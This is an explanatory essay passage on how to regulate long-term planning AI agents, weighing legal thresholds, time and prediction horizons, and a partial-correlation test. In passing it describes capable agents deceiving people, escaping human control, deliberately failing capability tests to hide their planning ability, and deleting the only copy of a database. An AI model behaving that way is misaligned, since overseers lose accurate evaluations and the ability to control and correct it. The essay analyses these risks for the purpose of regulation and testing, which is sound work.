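Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, propose that the law should not permit developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents". They argue that such agents have an incentive to deceive people and escape human control, and that testing is unlikely to reveal this in the most capable ones. They would also strictly control the resources needed to build them. A database abstract of the article also mentions mandatory reporting, because Cohen and colleagues want regulators to stop unlawful development before it produces such an agent.

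A rule of this kind needs a way to decide which agents it covers. The available tests could show that an agent is above a legal limit, but they couldn't certify that a capable agent is below it. An agent that carries out a sound plan over six months has shown that it can, but failure is much weaker evidence, because the agent may have had poor tools or may have failed deliberately. Cohen and colleagues' own doubts about testing apply here as well, since an agent that hides dangerous tendencies could also hide its planning ability.

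A single number set in law would be hard to defend. The same forecasters showed skill in 25-year forecasts about nuclear proliferation, but much less in those about borders. The same language model may predict 12 commands ahead on its own and more than 32 with a scratch copy. The law would therefore have to specify the domain, the tools and the threshold. Live tests of one-year plans would also finish too late to be useful for most models.

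Prediction alone does not make a system dangerous, as weather models show. A sensible rule would have to consider foresight together with the power to act and training that rewards distant results. The proposal to control how developers build these agents may be more practical than a limit on measured horizons, because regulators can inspect training methods and computing resources without the agent's cooperation. A long measured horizon could still trigger closer inspection.

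*Position* (2025) argues instead for regulating AI agents by the sequences of actions they take autonomously. These are easier to observe because a company can log them. But a sequence's length is a poor guide to the harm it does. The Alex Turner run was long and did little damage, while an agent can delete the only copy of a database with one action. Holtman's paper points to the option of building agents that plan over a short time horizon even if they could predict further.

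### Whether one general measure is enough

There is a reasonable case that a second horizon would only repeat the first, which would make testing it a waste. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and the Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated a single ability score for each AI from METR's data. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to the time horizons from METR's straight-line method.

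A general score can also answer important questions, such as how fast a company's models are improving. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR studied this using Anthropic's own benchmark index and found that progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR cautioned that the index covers easily verified tasks and might overstate real improvement. Such tasks provide quick feedback, so an index built from them could rise for years without showing whether foresight had improved.

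To find out, a tester could measure both horizons for the same models and correlate their logarithms. A high correlation would not be enough, because newer models are better at almost everything. The tester should remove the effect of release date with the partial correlation

$$r_{TP\cdot D} = \frac{r_{TP} - r_{TD}\,r_{PD}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{TD}^2)(1-r_{PD}^2)}}$$

where $T$ is the time horizon, $P$ the prediction horizon and $D$ the release date. Suppose the two horizons have a correlation of 0.85 with each other and each has a correlation of 0.9 with release date. The partial correlation is only 0.21. With 25 models, its 95% interval would run from about −0.2 to 0.6, so the test would settle very little.

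Noise also limits how high the correlation can go. If each test's scores correlate at 0.8 with its scores when repeated on the same models, two tests of the same ability would correlate at only about 0.8. The limit for the partial correlation would be lower, because models released at the same time differ less while the noise stays the same. A partial correlation close to that limit, with a narrow interval and in several domains, would be good evidence that one measure is enough.

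The tester should then try to predict which agents fail on tasks that require a long lookahead, such as a migration in which an early deletion ruins a later report. If adding the prediction horizon to the time horizon doesn't improve those predictions on new tasks, owners can skip the second test. If it does, a general score leaves out a difference between agents that matters for deciding when an agent may act alone.
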